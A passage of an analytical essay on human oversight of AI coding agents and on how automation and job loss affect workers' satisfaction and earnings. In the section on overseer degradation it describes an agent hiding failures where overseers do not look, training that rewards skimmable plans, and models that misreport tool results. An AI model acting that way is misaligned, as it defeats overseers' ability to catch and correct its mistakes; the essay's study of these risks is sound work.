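A more direct method is to plant known defects and see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge objected to a similar practice, artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. In the example, if the employer put a defect in every tenth change and the reviewer couldn't tell planted defects from real ones, the reviewer's estimate of the defect rate would stay near 10%. She would then check everything, even if the agent's own defect rate was 1% and a 5-minute check saved her less than a minute on average. The employer can reduce this problem by telling her afterwards which defects were planted.

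### Checks that stop producing evidence

A reviewer who stops checking also stops learning how reliable the system is. Suppose the reviewer in the low-cost case stops after seven clean checks, and six months later an update raises the agent's defect rate to 20%. A 5-minute check would now save 16 minutes on average. But she still believes the rate is 5.9%, which was a reasonable estimate when she last checked, and nothing in her daily work will correct it. A habituated reviewer has the same problem even though she still opens every change, because she isn't taking in what she sees.

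The trap isn't always complete, since missed defects have consequences and somebody has to spend the 100 minutes on repairs. A reviewer who does the repairs herself will soon find out that she missed something. She may never find out if another team does them a year later, or if the defect exposes a secret and nobody traces the leak. The consequences therefore correct her belief best when they come quickly and affect her directly.

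One solution is to keep checking a few changes even when the defects caught no longer justify the time. The calculation above included only those defects, not what the reviewer learns about the agent from each check. If she picks one change in 20 at random, she spends only 5 minutes a day. After the update, each spot check has a 16% chance of catching a defect, so her first catch comes after about six working days on average, by which time about 25 defects have got through.

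But she also has to give that first catch enough weight. Suppose she had made one spot check every working day for the six months before the update and found no errors. If she counted old and new checks equally, her estimate would take about 80 more spot checks, or about four months, to rise above 6.25% again. A long good record makes her slow to notice a change unless she discounts evidence from before the update, which she can do only if somebody tells her about the update.

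The evidence can also come from other people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposed a framework with at least three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects individual outputs, such as when a radiologist fixes an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, developers or others review results across many cases and retrain or redesign the system if its performance drifts. In compliance oversight, officers enforce regulations and contracts. Someone who tracks defects across a department could notice the update's effect within days, even if no individual reviewer had kept checking.

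Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a reviewer who reads everything carefully but catches nothing isn't providing effective oversight. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

### How working habits set

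New members of a team that has stopped checking may never start doing so. Organisations, like individual reviewers, can get stuck with early decisions. In *Windows of Opportunity*, Tyre and Orlikowski (1994) studied how three manufacturing and service organisations adapted new technologies. They found that people had only a brief window after a technology's introduction in which to explore and change it, whereas researchers had often assumed that organisations adapt gradually as they gain experience. After this window, growing routine limited further changes, and the technology and the habits around it tended to become fixed, often with problems still unsolved. Later changes came in episodes that began when something unexpected happened or users discovered something new.

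*Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, an article for managers, reports that effort and attention often declined dramatically after the first few months, because people had production work to do and came to take the technology for granted. This suggests that a team adopting a coding agent will decide in its first weeks which changes someone must read and which commands the agent may run without asking, and then leave those rules alone. Rules that made sense for the original agent may still be in force after several updates. One reviewer's decision to stop reading a certain kind of change after seven clean checks can become the whole team's habit, which new employees adopt without having seen any of the evidence. Sociologists use the term *normalisation of deviance* for the process in which such a habit breaks a safety rule and the team comes to see it as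 acceptable.

How well this applies to AI depends on what counts as an introduction. The engineers Vella and Blincoe studied switched tools often. If each new tool opens a window, AI would give teams more chances to revise their habits than a new machine gave a factory. But when a company updates the model behind a familiar interface, nothing looks new to users, so the update may open no window even if the agent now fails in different ways.

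Managers can also create opportunities for change deliberately. *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations* reports that leading Japanese organisations showed the same pattern of bursts of change between periods of routine, but that their managers actively took advantage of it. A software team could do something similar by scheduling a review of its approval rules every few months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

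Orlikowski later put more weight on continuous change. AcaWiki's *Improvising organizational transformation over time*, a summary of her study of one firm, describes people who kept adapting their work, so many of the changes were unforeseen. She thought the details were probably specific to that firm but that the general process was not. The two findings may be compatible, since formal rules can stay the same and deliberate modifications can stop while daily practice keeps changing. A team's written policy might say that someone reads every change years after people have stopped doing so, and an organisation that looked only at the policy would conclude that nothing had changed.

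Tyre and Orlikowski's evidence comes from three organisations and from technologies that users mostly had to modify themselves. Their findings are a reason to be careful about early evaluations of AI. A team may still be experimenting when surveyed in the second month and have settled into a routine by the twelfth, so any difference between the two surveys could come from the end of the experimenting rather than from the AI.

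### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, combine many of these ideas into a pessimistic argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has her own work to do, more material to check than she can read and a stream of requests for approval, so she stops paying close attention to what she approves. She also does less of the underlying work, and less of the questioning and evidence-gathering that go with it, so she becomes worse at judging the agent. By the time the agent makes a serious mistake, she is poorly prepared to catch it.

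AI agents could create a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers often train language models on human feedback and evaluate agents partly by how users respond. If a tired overseer approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts the approval as a success, training will favour plans that read well and are easy to skim. These plans get even less scrutiny, and the next round of training reinforces the effect, even if no developer intends it. An agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could also hide its failures there. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility. The studies they cite support parts of it, for example by finding that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, but not the whole cycle.

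Their slogan also covers two different mechanisms. Much of their evidence concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Those people lost practice, which is Bainbridge's mechanism, and would have done so even without being asked to oversee anything. Approval fatigue, by contrast, comes from overseeing. Practising the work without AI should help with lost skill, while breaks, rotation and fewer prompts should help with fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues recommend all of these, along with having overseers write down their own judgement before they see the agent's and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

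The best objection to their argument, which they discuss themselves, is that people will adapt. On this view the effects are real but modest, and they will shrink as people learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. Employers who redesign jobs around today's findings may be planning for a temporary phase. The theories in this section strengthen the objection. Some of the decline in checking may be a sound response to improving systems. Complaints from the first months of using agents may also reflect that teams had not yet worked out which actions need a person's approval.

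Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. This is their strongest point, because a bad search result usually does no harm until the user acts on it, but deleting a database does harm immediately. They also point to the growing number of people who report trouble staying attentive, though this is weaker evidence because a difficult transition would produce the same reports. Finally, they argue that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Faster change could also make agents more reliable and easier to oversee, but they cite research in which improving models' reasoning made the models more likely to invent tools or misreport what tools had done.

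Whether the objection succeeds also depends on what "adapt" means. If it means that approving things stops feeling tiring, habituation could cause this while the checks got worse. If it means getting better at catching the agent's mistakes, Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that experts are complacent too suggests that experience alone won't be enough. The objection is more convincing when applied to organisations, which can reduce the number of prompts, plant defects to test their reviewers and give people time to work without the agent. But Tyre and Orlikowski's evidence suggests that organisations make most such changes soon after a technology arrives or after something goes wrong.

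## Long-run records of job loss and earlier automation

Some surveys have interviewed the same people every year for decades, so economists can see what happened to those who lost their jobs. They can also use old census records to study workers whose occupation a machine took over. Coding agents are too new for anyone to have followed workers for that long after their arrival. The older records can show whether satisfaction and earnings returned to baseline, but they contain almost nothing about how carefully people checked work, because nobody measured it.

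### Comparing people with themselves

The German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, has asked them every year since 1984 how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 (completely dissatisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used the first twenty rounds, with about 131,000 answers from West Germans aged 16 to 60, to trace life satisfaction before and after six events: unemployment, layoff, marriage, divorce, widowhood and the birth of a child.

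Comparing the unemployed with the employed at a single moment would mislead, because unhappier people are more likely to become unemployed in the first place. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each person's answers with the same person's answers in other years. Their equation for unemployment is, in simplified form:

satisfaction = *α* + controls + *θ*₀*U*₀ + *θ*₁*U*₁ + … + *θ*₅*U*₅ + error

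*α* is the person's own usual level of satisfaction, which accounts for anything about them that never changes, such as temperament. *U*₀ equals 1 in a year when the person has been unemployed for less than twelve months, and 0 otherwise. *U*₁ is defined the same way for one to two years of unemployment, and so on up to *U*₅ for five years or more. The controls include age, health, household income, marital status and the calendar year. Each *θ* is a *lag coefficient*, the number of points by which satisfaction differs at that stage of unemployment. A second equation covers the four years before the event in the same way, and its *lead coefficients* show whether satisfaction had already started to change.

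If people never get used to unemployment, the lag coefficients should all be about equally negative. If they partly get used to it, the coefficients shrink toward zero but remain significantly negative. Clark and colleagues call adaptation complete when the later coefficients no longer differ significantly from zero.

That criterion is easier to meet when few people are left to observe. Women who had been unemployed for four to five years were 0.34 points less satisfied, but this estimate comes from 27 observations and has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.9 to +0.2. It is consistent with either a complete recovery or a loss larger than the 0.53 points of the first year.

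The lead coefficients matter for choosing a baseline. Men's satisfaction was 0.49 points below its usual level in the year before a divorce and only 0.07 below it in the year after. If a study began in the last year of the marriage, divorce would appear to make men happier almost at once. Leads are also harder to interpret than lags. Men were already 0.27 points less satisfied in the year before they became unemployed, perhaps because they expected to lose their jobs. But something else, such as a quarrel with a manager, could have both made a man unhappy and led to his dismissal.

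People's satisfaction changes with age, so even a complete return to baseline can hide an effect. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* describes a study in which Yap, Anusic and Lucas confirmed that people who marry return to their earlier level of satisfaction. Similar people who stayed single became less satisfied over the same years, so the married people ended up more satisfied than them. A workforce that feels as it did before AI arrived could likewise be better or worse off than it would have been without AI.

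### Unemployment and the events people get over

Clark and colleagues' estimates for men show how unusual unemployment is. The figures are points on the 0–10 scale.

| Event | Year before | First year | Third year | Five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −0.27 | −0.76 | −0.59 | −0.52 |
| Layoff | −0.16 | −0.25 | +0.01 | +0.06 |
| Marriage | +0.32 | +0.31 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Divorce | −0.49 | −0.07 | +0.21 | +0.56 |
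| Widowhood | −0.14 | −1.02 | −0.27 | +0.31 |
| Birth of a child | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.16 | −0.06 |

Only unemployment still has a large negative effect after five years. The table understates the loss because it compares unemployment with years outside the labour force, for example as a student. Men's years in work were 0.23 points better than those years, so men who went from a job into unemployment lost about one point, compared with about 0.8 for major health problems. Women lost a little over half a point, and their loss seems to shrink after four years, although by then the numbers are very small.

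Widowhood did more damage at first, about a full point for both sexes, but most of the effect was gone after two years. Diener and colleagues reported earlier analyses of the same panel that showed a much slower recovery from widowhood and lasting harm from divorce, so the results for both events seem to depend partly on the statistical model. Unemployment had a lasting effect in both sets of analyses.

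Clark and colleagues found that being laid off lowered men's satisfaction beyond the effect of being out of work. They counted people as laid off if their job ended through dismissal or a plant closure, whether or not they soon found another. Laid-off men were 0.25 points less satisfied in the first year and 0.20 in the second, and after that the effect was gone. The equation controls for whether someone is currently working, so these figures measure what the layoff itself adds. Controlling for household income might hide part of the harm, but the pattern stayed the same when Clark and colleagues left income and health out.

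Clark and Georgellis (2010), in *Back to Baseline in Britain*, applied the same method to British panel data from 1991 to 2006. They again found rapid recovery from most events, although widowhood affected women for longer than men. Men who had been unemployed for five years or more were still less satisfied. Too few women stayed unemployed beyond two years to show what happened to them.

Clark and Georgellis also used a twelve-question mental-health questionnaire, covering things like strain, sleep and confidence, and got similar results. Respondents report whether they have a feeling more than usual, which makes the result for unemployed men more impressive. A man who has felt low for five years might consider that usual and report nothing wrong. Yet men who had been unemployed that long still scored worse, which suggests that their sense of what was usual had not fully adjusted to their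 new circumstances.

Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2004), in *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction*, followed more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years. Life satisfaction fell by about half a point when people became unemployed and, on average, did not fully recover even after they found new jobs. Economists call a loss that outlasts its cause *scarring*. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly the next time. Some laid-off people go straight into another job without a spell of unemployment, which may explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and the quick recovery from layoffs.

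Life events can affect life satisfaction, which is a judgement, differently from mood. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2011) is a meta-analysis of 188 publications, covering 313 samples and 65,911 people. It examined four family events and four work events (unemployment, re-employment, retirement and relocation). Most events had stronger and more consistent effects on life satisfaction than on mood. *The Emotional Timeline of Unemployment* reports that changes in unemployed people's emotions are shorter-lived, while their life satisfaction does not recover as long as they are out of work. A programmer might similarly be cheerful on most days and still think her career has got worse, so a survey of mood alone could miss a lasting loss.

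Some researchers think lasting harm is rarer than these averages suggest. Live Science's *Unemployment Has Little Long-Term Effect on Mental Health* describes an analysis led by the psychologist Isaac Galatzer-Levy, in which the vast majority of people who lost their jobs eventually became as satisfied as they had been before. The average can stay down even when most people recover. If 80% recovered completely and 20% remained 2.5 points below their old level, the average loss would still be half a point. Differences between samples may also explain part of the disagreement, because Clark and colleagues' lag coefficients describe only people who were still unemployed.

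The state of the labour market probably also matters. A German study by a researcher quoted in PsyPost found relatively small, temporary falls in happiness after unemployment. The falls seemed larger in the 1990s and early 2000s, when German unemployment was much higher, and the researcher suspects that finding a new job later became easier. Much of Clark and colleagues' data comes from that earlier period, so their estimates may be too pessimistic for someone who loses a job when employers are hiring.

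### Earnings, occupations and places

In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) used the same before-and-after method to study pay, following long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms through administrative records. In the long run these workers earned about 25% a year less than they otherwise would have. Their losses began before they left, much as satisfaction falls before unemployment, and were large even for those who found jobs in similar firms.

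Slower change did far less damage in Sweden. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2023) found that working in an occupation that later shrank cost people, on average, no more than 2 to 5% of their total earnings between 1986 and 2013. Workers who started near the bottom of their occupation's pay range lost up to 8 to 11%.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to because they cover different groups. The Pennsylvania figure describes people who had left a failing firm, while the Swedish one averages over everyone who had been in the occupation, including those who kept their jobs or moved before they had to. An employer that adopts AI and stops replacing people who retire will probably cause losses closer to the Swedish ones. If it closes a department, the Pennsylvania figure is a better guide for the people in it, especially those who had worked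 there for many years.

The best historical parallel to AI may be the telephone exchange, where machines took over operators' central task of connecting calls. In the early 1900s, telephone operator was among the most common jobs for American women. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied how AT&T put mechanical switching into more than half of the US telephone network between 1920 and 1940. AT&T converted cities at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities that already had mechanical switching with cities that did not.

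They looked separately at young women who would have become operators and at women who already were. For the first group, they compared successive generations in each city before and after the conversion. Most of the operator jobs disappeared, but young women's overall employment did not fall. Growth in clerical and lower-skill service jobs made up for the loss, and some of these jobs were in new kinds of work.

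The women already at the switchboards did worse. Because many women change their surnames on marriage, Feigenbaum and Gross used genealogical records to trace the operators to the next census ten years later. In a research summary for the Cato Institute, they explain that they compared operators with other working women matched on age, race, marital status, children and neighbourhood, in cities that did and did not automate. A decade after the conversion, the former operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or no longer working. *Adjusting to Automation*, a Broadstreet post by one of the two economists, adds that very few held other jobs in the telephone industry, despite the company's publicity about retraining them.

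Two censuses ten years apart can't show what happened to workers in between. A woman in a worse job in 1930 might have been recovering steadily since 1925, or might have lost a second job in 1929. Yearly interviews like those in the German panel would distinguish these cases, but nobody interviewed switchboard operators that way.

Competition from Chinese imports produced the same split between newcomers and incumbents. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) tracked American workers and the areas where they lived from 2000 to 2019. Employment in the areas most exposed to imports more than recovered after 2010, mainly because young adults and immigrants took their first jobs there, often in low-paid services. Few former factory workers moved into the new jobs, and the people who had been working in these areas when the imports arrived did not fully regain their lost earnings.

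What happened in the converted cities and exposed counties was closer to replacement than adaptation, though total employment alone would have suggested that people had adapted. A company could make the same mistake. If a survey finds a software team content five years after agents arrived, the content employees may be the ones who were there before, or they may be new employees who never expected to write much code by hand.

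### How far AI resembles these shocks

Most people who use AI at work still have their jobs, so the findings on unemployment apply directly only to those who lose theirs. An engineer who goes from writing code to reviewing it keeps her salary and her colleagues. She may recover as laid-off people in Germany did, or she may stay dissatisfied because she faces the unwelcome part of the job every day. Clark and colleagues did not study people whose work changed while they kept their jobs, so their results don't show which is more likely.

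The importance of finding another job should carry over to AI more easily. If one company uses AI to cut its programming staff while others are hiring, the programmers it lets go are in roughly the same position as the laid-off Germans who recovered within two years. If AI reduces demand for programmers everywhere at once, more of them will face long unemployment, which people did not get used to. As switchboards closed, clerical and service jobs grew outside the telephone industry, but similar growth elsewhere is not guaranteed this time.

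Harm that begins before a job loss may also last, but the German lead coefficients come only from people who later lost their jobs. Many of the workers who now fear that AI will replace them will not be replaced, and the estimates don't cover such people. To find out whether the fear itself does lasting harm, researchers would need a panel survey that measures it.

Lucas and colleagues found that a second spell of unemployment hurts as much as the first. This is a reason, though a weak one, not to assume that workers will cope better with each new AI tool. Changing tools is a much smaller disruption than losing a job, and it may teach people something useful about the next change.

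Event-time comparisons need an event with a date, preferably one that the people affected did not choose. AT&T decided when to convert a city, and the operators had no say. The biggest difference with AI is that a programmer often starts using it when she feels like it and uses it a little more each month. If she starts because she is bored, or because a new manager has made her more ambitious, her satisfaction will already be changing for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing her with her earlier self doesn't correct for this, because it removes only differences that stay constant. An employer could get a better comparison by giving a tool to some teams a year before others and choosing the order at random.

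### Employment since AI arrived

The most discussed sign so far of an effect of AI on jobs concerns young workers. In the August 2026 update to their study of American employment, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They also concluded that displacement was not widespread, so the finding concerns people at the start of their careers.

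The gap may have other causes. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Both changes would have hurt young programmers even without language models. The Stanford economists had earlier tried to account for this by comparing jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same company. This removes any shock that affects the whole company equally, but not a decision to cut junior programmers in particular, which a company might make to save money, because of AI, or for both reasons.

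Young women's employment at telephone switchboards fell by far more than 19% in the 1930s, yet young women as a group were as likely to be working as before. An employment gap within exposed occupations therefore can't show whether young people are out of work or doing other work. If they are doing other work, the important questions are what it pays and whether they can return.

Danish records point to much smaller effects up to 2024. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%. This is strong evidence about the first two years of chatbots but weaker evidence about 2026,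 because the second survey took place in 2024, before coding agents had spread widely.

The two studies can both be right, since they concern different people. Humlum and Vestergaard mainly measured what happened to people who already had jobs, and an employer can leave their pay and hours unchanged while hiring fewer graduates. That would be the opposite of the telephone case, where existing workers suffered most of the harm. However, experienced workers may still lose their jobs later, and a few years of data would not show those losses.

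In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) estimated which workers would cope best with losing a job to AI. They scored occupations on workers' savings and age, how well their skills transfer, and how many jobs there are nearby. Most workers in highly exposed occupations scored above the median, which is plausible, since many are well-paid professionals in large cities. About 6 million workers, roughly 4% of the workforce, were both highly exposed and poorly placed to change jobs. The scores are predictions based on workers' circumstances, and savings would not help a lawyer find work if every law firm had stopped hiring.

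Most of the 6 million are women, and most work in clerical or administrative jobs. Clerical work was one of the main sources of jobs for young women after telephone switchboards were automated, so work that replaced those lost jobs is now among the most exposed to AI.

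## Surveys and panels of workers since AI arrived

Most people who start working with AI keep their jobs, and most of what researchers know about how they feel comes from surveys. The broadest studies have found little or no effect on average job satisfaction. These findings don't show that workers have got used to AI, because that would require an initial reaction, and few of the studies could have detected one.

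### Two European studies that found little harm

The economists Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella used data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly survey, to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI from 2000 to 2020. Their main measure rates exposure by the tasks people do, so a worker can count as exposed without having used AI. According to Workplace Insight's *Workplace AI doesn't appear to be having a negative effect on wellbeing*, they found no significant average effect on life satisfaction, job satisfaction or mental health. Exposed workers rated their physical health slightly better and worked slightly fewer hours, without losing income.

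When the economists used workers' own reports of exposure instead, they found small negative effects on job and life satisfaction. Self-reports can mislead, because a worker who already dislikes her job may be quicker to notice AI in it. An earlier version of the study, IZA's *How exposure to artificial intelligence affects worker well-being* (2023), found that exposed workers had reported lower life satisfaction since 2015 and a notable fall in job satisfaction, but no change in mental health. Since the same team reached different conclusions from the same panel, the effect is probably small or hard to measure.

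Rating workers' exposure by their tasks can also hide a large effect on a few of them. Suppose one exposed worker in ten actually used AI, and each user's life satisfaction fell by half a point, about as much as it fell when people in the same panel became unemployed. The average for exposed workers would fall by only 0.05 points, which a survey could easily miss. The data also end two years before ChatGPT appeared, leave out younger workers and come from a country with strong job protection.

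Statistics Finland asked 5,742 employees in 2023 whether their workplace used AI, such as chatbots, machine translation or speech recognition, and whether they worked with it themselves. About 9% worked with it themselves. Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI and Worker Well-Being*, found that these users were 0.13 points more satisfied with their jobs, on a five-point scale, than people in workplaces without AI. After they adjusted for occupation, education, health and similar factors, the gap shrank to 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to +0.14. This interval makes a large average harm unlikely but is consistent with a modest benefit.

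Personal users were also more engaged, meaning more enthusiastic and energetic at work, by 12% of a standard deviation. For the roughly one hundred people who fully agreed that AI was essential to their work, the figure was 36%. But when Bryson and colleagues also accounted for supervisors' support, relations with colleagues and chances to develop, the difference disappeared for personal users as a group and halved for the most intensive users. Good workplaces may both adopt AI and engage their staff, or AI may give people more chances to develop. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations.

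Bryson and colleagues also found that fear of replacement had not grown. In 2018, 7.9% of Finnish employees expected technology to replace their work, and in 2023, 7.8% did, though the survey's switch from face-to-face interviews to an online form weakens the comparison. In 2023 the fear was more common among people who used AI themselves (15.5%) than in workplaces without it (5.4%). The researchers also followed the 2018 respondents through official records up to 2023. Those who had feared replacement were no more likely than others to change occupation or start studying, and their risk of becoming unemployed was higher only in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

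Other surveys find opposite associations between AI and workers' well-being, perhaps because they define AI differently. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, which covers US employees in 2026, counts the kinds of task for which a person uses AI. People with a count one standard deviation higher were about 0.1 standard deviations more satisfied with their lives. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, which covers more than 8,000 employees in 27 European countries, finds a weak association in the opposite direction. Its measure of AI exposure includes software that allocates work and tracks employees, and having an algorithm assign your shifts is a very different experience from asking a chatbot to draft a letter.

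### The Gallup panel and the role of managers

The Gallup panel that Makridis used runs to early 2026, later than the European data. Gallup asks people how often they use AI in their own role. It asked about AI once a year until 2024 and has asked every quarter since spring 2025.

Makridis's main finding is that the link between AI use and workers' burnout and satisfaction depends on whether they say their organisation has communicated a clear plan for using AI. Among workers who said it had not, those who used AI at least a few times a week were 0.115 standard deviations more burned out and 0.054 less satisfied than those who hardly used it. Among workers who said it had, the burnout gap was about 0.04, and frequent users were about 0.09 more satisfied.

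Day-to-day management seems to matter more than formal announcements. Workers who had recently received meaningful feedback were more likely to say that the plan was clear, which Makridis takes as a sign that employees infer a strategy from how their managers behave. Frequent users who trusted leadership more also had larger productivity gains by their own estimates, and this link held when he compared people with their own earlier answers.

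The evidence that managers matter weakened when Makridis compared each worker with herself over time. A clear AI plan was still linked to engagement, but no longer detectably to burnout or satisfaction. Much of the original pattern therefore probably reflects which people work for which employers. Each worker also rates both the plan and her own engagement, so one who has come to like her employer may describe its AI plan as clear and herself as engaged. Makridis doesn't claim to have proved cause and effect. He is affiliated with Gallup, which sells management advice.

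He looked separately at people who had changed employers, since a new employer brings a new approach to AI. The differences were largest in this group. Without a clear plan, frequent AI use was associated with 0.27 standard deviations more burnout and 0.24 less satisfaction, and a clear plan offset most of both differences. These estimates rest on fewer than 4,000 observations, and people who have just changed jobs have unusual feelings about work for reasons unrelated to AI.

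The people who decide how to introduce AI use it more than most of their staff. By the end of 2025, just over 40% of senior leaders used it frequently, compared with just over 20% of employees who don't manage anyone. A leader who uses AI to summarise reports may find it hard to imagine checking an agent's work all day.

### Rising and then falling satisfaction

Schulz, Bendig and two colleagues found that employees' satisfaction rises with their company's adoption of AI up to a point and then falls. The study followed 509 large US companies from 2009 to 2020, according to *Curse or Blessing?*, their summary for the Journal of Management Studies. They measured adoption by how much managers discussed AI with financial analysts, and satisfaction by 2.4 million reviews on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers. Their explanation is that AI first removes repetitive work and later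 takes over central tasks, which reduces people's autonomy and status. They also interviewed 11 employees and managers, who welcomed AI that checked for errors but became sceptical when it overruled their judgement.

This curve relates satisfaction to the amount of AI, not to time. A company that adopted a little AI and then stopped would stay on the rising part of the curve. A company that added more every year would see satisfaction rise and then fall, even if workers' reactions to a given amount of AI never changed. The fall might look like early enthusiasm wearing off, but it would be a response to the added AI, and waiting would not reverse it.

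How much a company talks about AI is also only a rough measure of how much its employees use it. The Finnish results point the other way, since the most intensive users there were the most engaged. Bryson and colleagues suggest that people who write Glassdoor reviews may be unusually enthusiastic or unusually affected. The two studies also measure different things, and an employee may enjoy using AI heavily while disliking its effect on the company.

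Companies that often experimented with new tools and methods reached the turning point later, possibly because their employees were more used to change. This is one of the few survey findings to suggest that experience of change helps people cope with AI, but it could also mean that people who dislike change avoid such companies.

### What people do with the time they save

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Among those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week, it had cut working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of these users had saved almost no time.

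Workers who saved more time did not produce more. The correlation between time saved and change in output was only 0.008. Suh and Oh conclude that people took most of the gain as leisure on the job. They estimate that the share of work time that AI users spent not working rose by 1.3 percentage points. That seems to be about half an hour a week, or a third of the time saved, so leisure may explain less than they suggest. Some of the remaining time may have gone into other tasks.

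Users who saved more time also reported a larger improvement in satisfaction, but the difference was tiny: the average time saving of 3.8% corresponded to about 0.15 points on a scale from −5 to +5. Over a third of users said that their output had fallen, and about 40% of these said that they were not yet used to the tools. If unfamiliarity is the reason, some of the lost output should return as people learn.

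Irish workers described their saved time differently. *Engagement with AI at work growing, survey finds* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports a survey of more than 3,000 workers in which about 60% of AI users said they put the time into more complex or creative tasks, and few reported more breaks or time off. Only 4.7% said AI had raised their earnings, and most thought their employers got the benefit. The wording of the questions may explain part of the contrast with Korea. Suh and Oh asked people for their hours at work and their hours of actual work, while Irish workers who took more breaks had to admit it.

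Suh and Oh think that workers keep the time AI saves partly because their output targets have not changed. If so, the improvement in satisfaction depends on managers not raising the targets. A worker used to slower afternoons would experience a higher target as a loss, even if it only returned her to her pace before AI. A 2025 survey could record her satisfaction before the target rose and miss any later drop.

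### Why a flat average is hard to interpret

Suppose researchers measured a worker's satisfaction every quarter for a year after she started using AI and compared it with her satisfaction before. The figures below are invented.

| What happens | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of users gain 0.4, half lose 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
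| Early enthusiasm, then decline | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Dip, then recovery | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |

Averaging results over the year would show no effect in the first three cases. Interviewing people once, in the fourth quarter, would show none in the first, second and fourth, although only the last case is hedonic adaptation.

Overall job satisfaction could quite plausibly stay the same even when AI changes the work. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots and many had reorganised people's tasks, although chatbots had not measurably changed pay or hours. Someone with the same pay, hours and colleagues may give her job the same rating as before, even if she now spends her mornings checking a machine's work. Her answers to questions about concentration or pride in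 the work might change.

The Finnish data can reveal effects that cancel out because they record who feared replacement. Compared with people who had neither AI at work nor this fear, AI users without the fear were 0.08 points more satisfied, and users with it were 0.20 points less satisfied. About 15% of users had the fear, so the average across both groups is about +0.04, close to the flat overall result. The estimate for fearful users is imprecise because there were only about 90 of them. People who feared replacement were also less satisfied in workplaces without AI, so the fear may matter more than the tool. The Gallup data can also reveal cancelling effects when broken down by employer.

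Most of these studies use old data. The German and Glassdoor data end in 2020 and the Finnish survey dates from 2023, so they cannot show how people react to AI agents. The Gallup panel extends into the period when coding agents were spreading quickly, but its question covers any use of AI, so an engineer who supervises five agents gives the same answer as an accountant who asks a chatbot for formulas every day.

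None of the studies can detect a dip and recovery within a few months. The German panel interviews people only once a year. Gallup's quarterly questions could in principle catch a dip since 2025, but Makridis's comparisons pool all of a person's surveys, regardless of how recently that person started using AI.

Some workers stop using AI, which also complicates the survey results. In the Gallup panel, 7% of frequent users had stopped by the next survey they answered and another 16% had cut back, while about 17% of occasional users had stopped. If the people who dislike AI are the ones who stop, the remaining users will look more content each year even if no individual has adapted. Researchers can check for this by following the people who stop, which requires a panel rather than a series of separate surveys.

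Opinions of AI can also worsen while job satisfaction holds steady. Infobae's *Trabajadores están decepcionados con el impacto de la IA* (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 39% of US employees said AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Two yearly totals can't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones using AI more, so they don't establish Infobae's interpretation that disappointment grows with use.

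### The honeymoon pattern

Research on job changes shows why the time since AI adoption matters. In *The relationship between employee job change and job satisfaction*, Boswell, Boudreau and Tichy (2005) tracked managers' satisfaction before and after they changed jobs. Satisfaction was low before a voluntary move, rose just after it and then declined, a pattern they called the honeymoon-hangover effect. In *A Study of New Labor Market Entrants' Job Satisfaction Trajectories*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2024) describe later studies that found the same pattern, in which satisfaction tends to return to baseline once people settle in.

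Starting to use AI could produce something similar. A programmer who is fed up with routine work tries an agent, enjoys the novelty and compares it with the tedium she just escaped. A year later she has mostly forgotten the tedium and notices the agent's faults. Researchers who surveyed her only then might blame AI for a decline that would have followed any welcome change. If they surveyed her in the first month, they would overstate the benefit.

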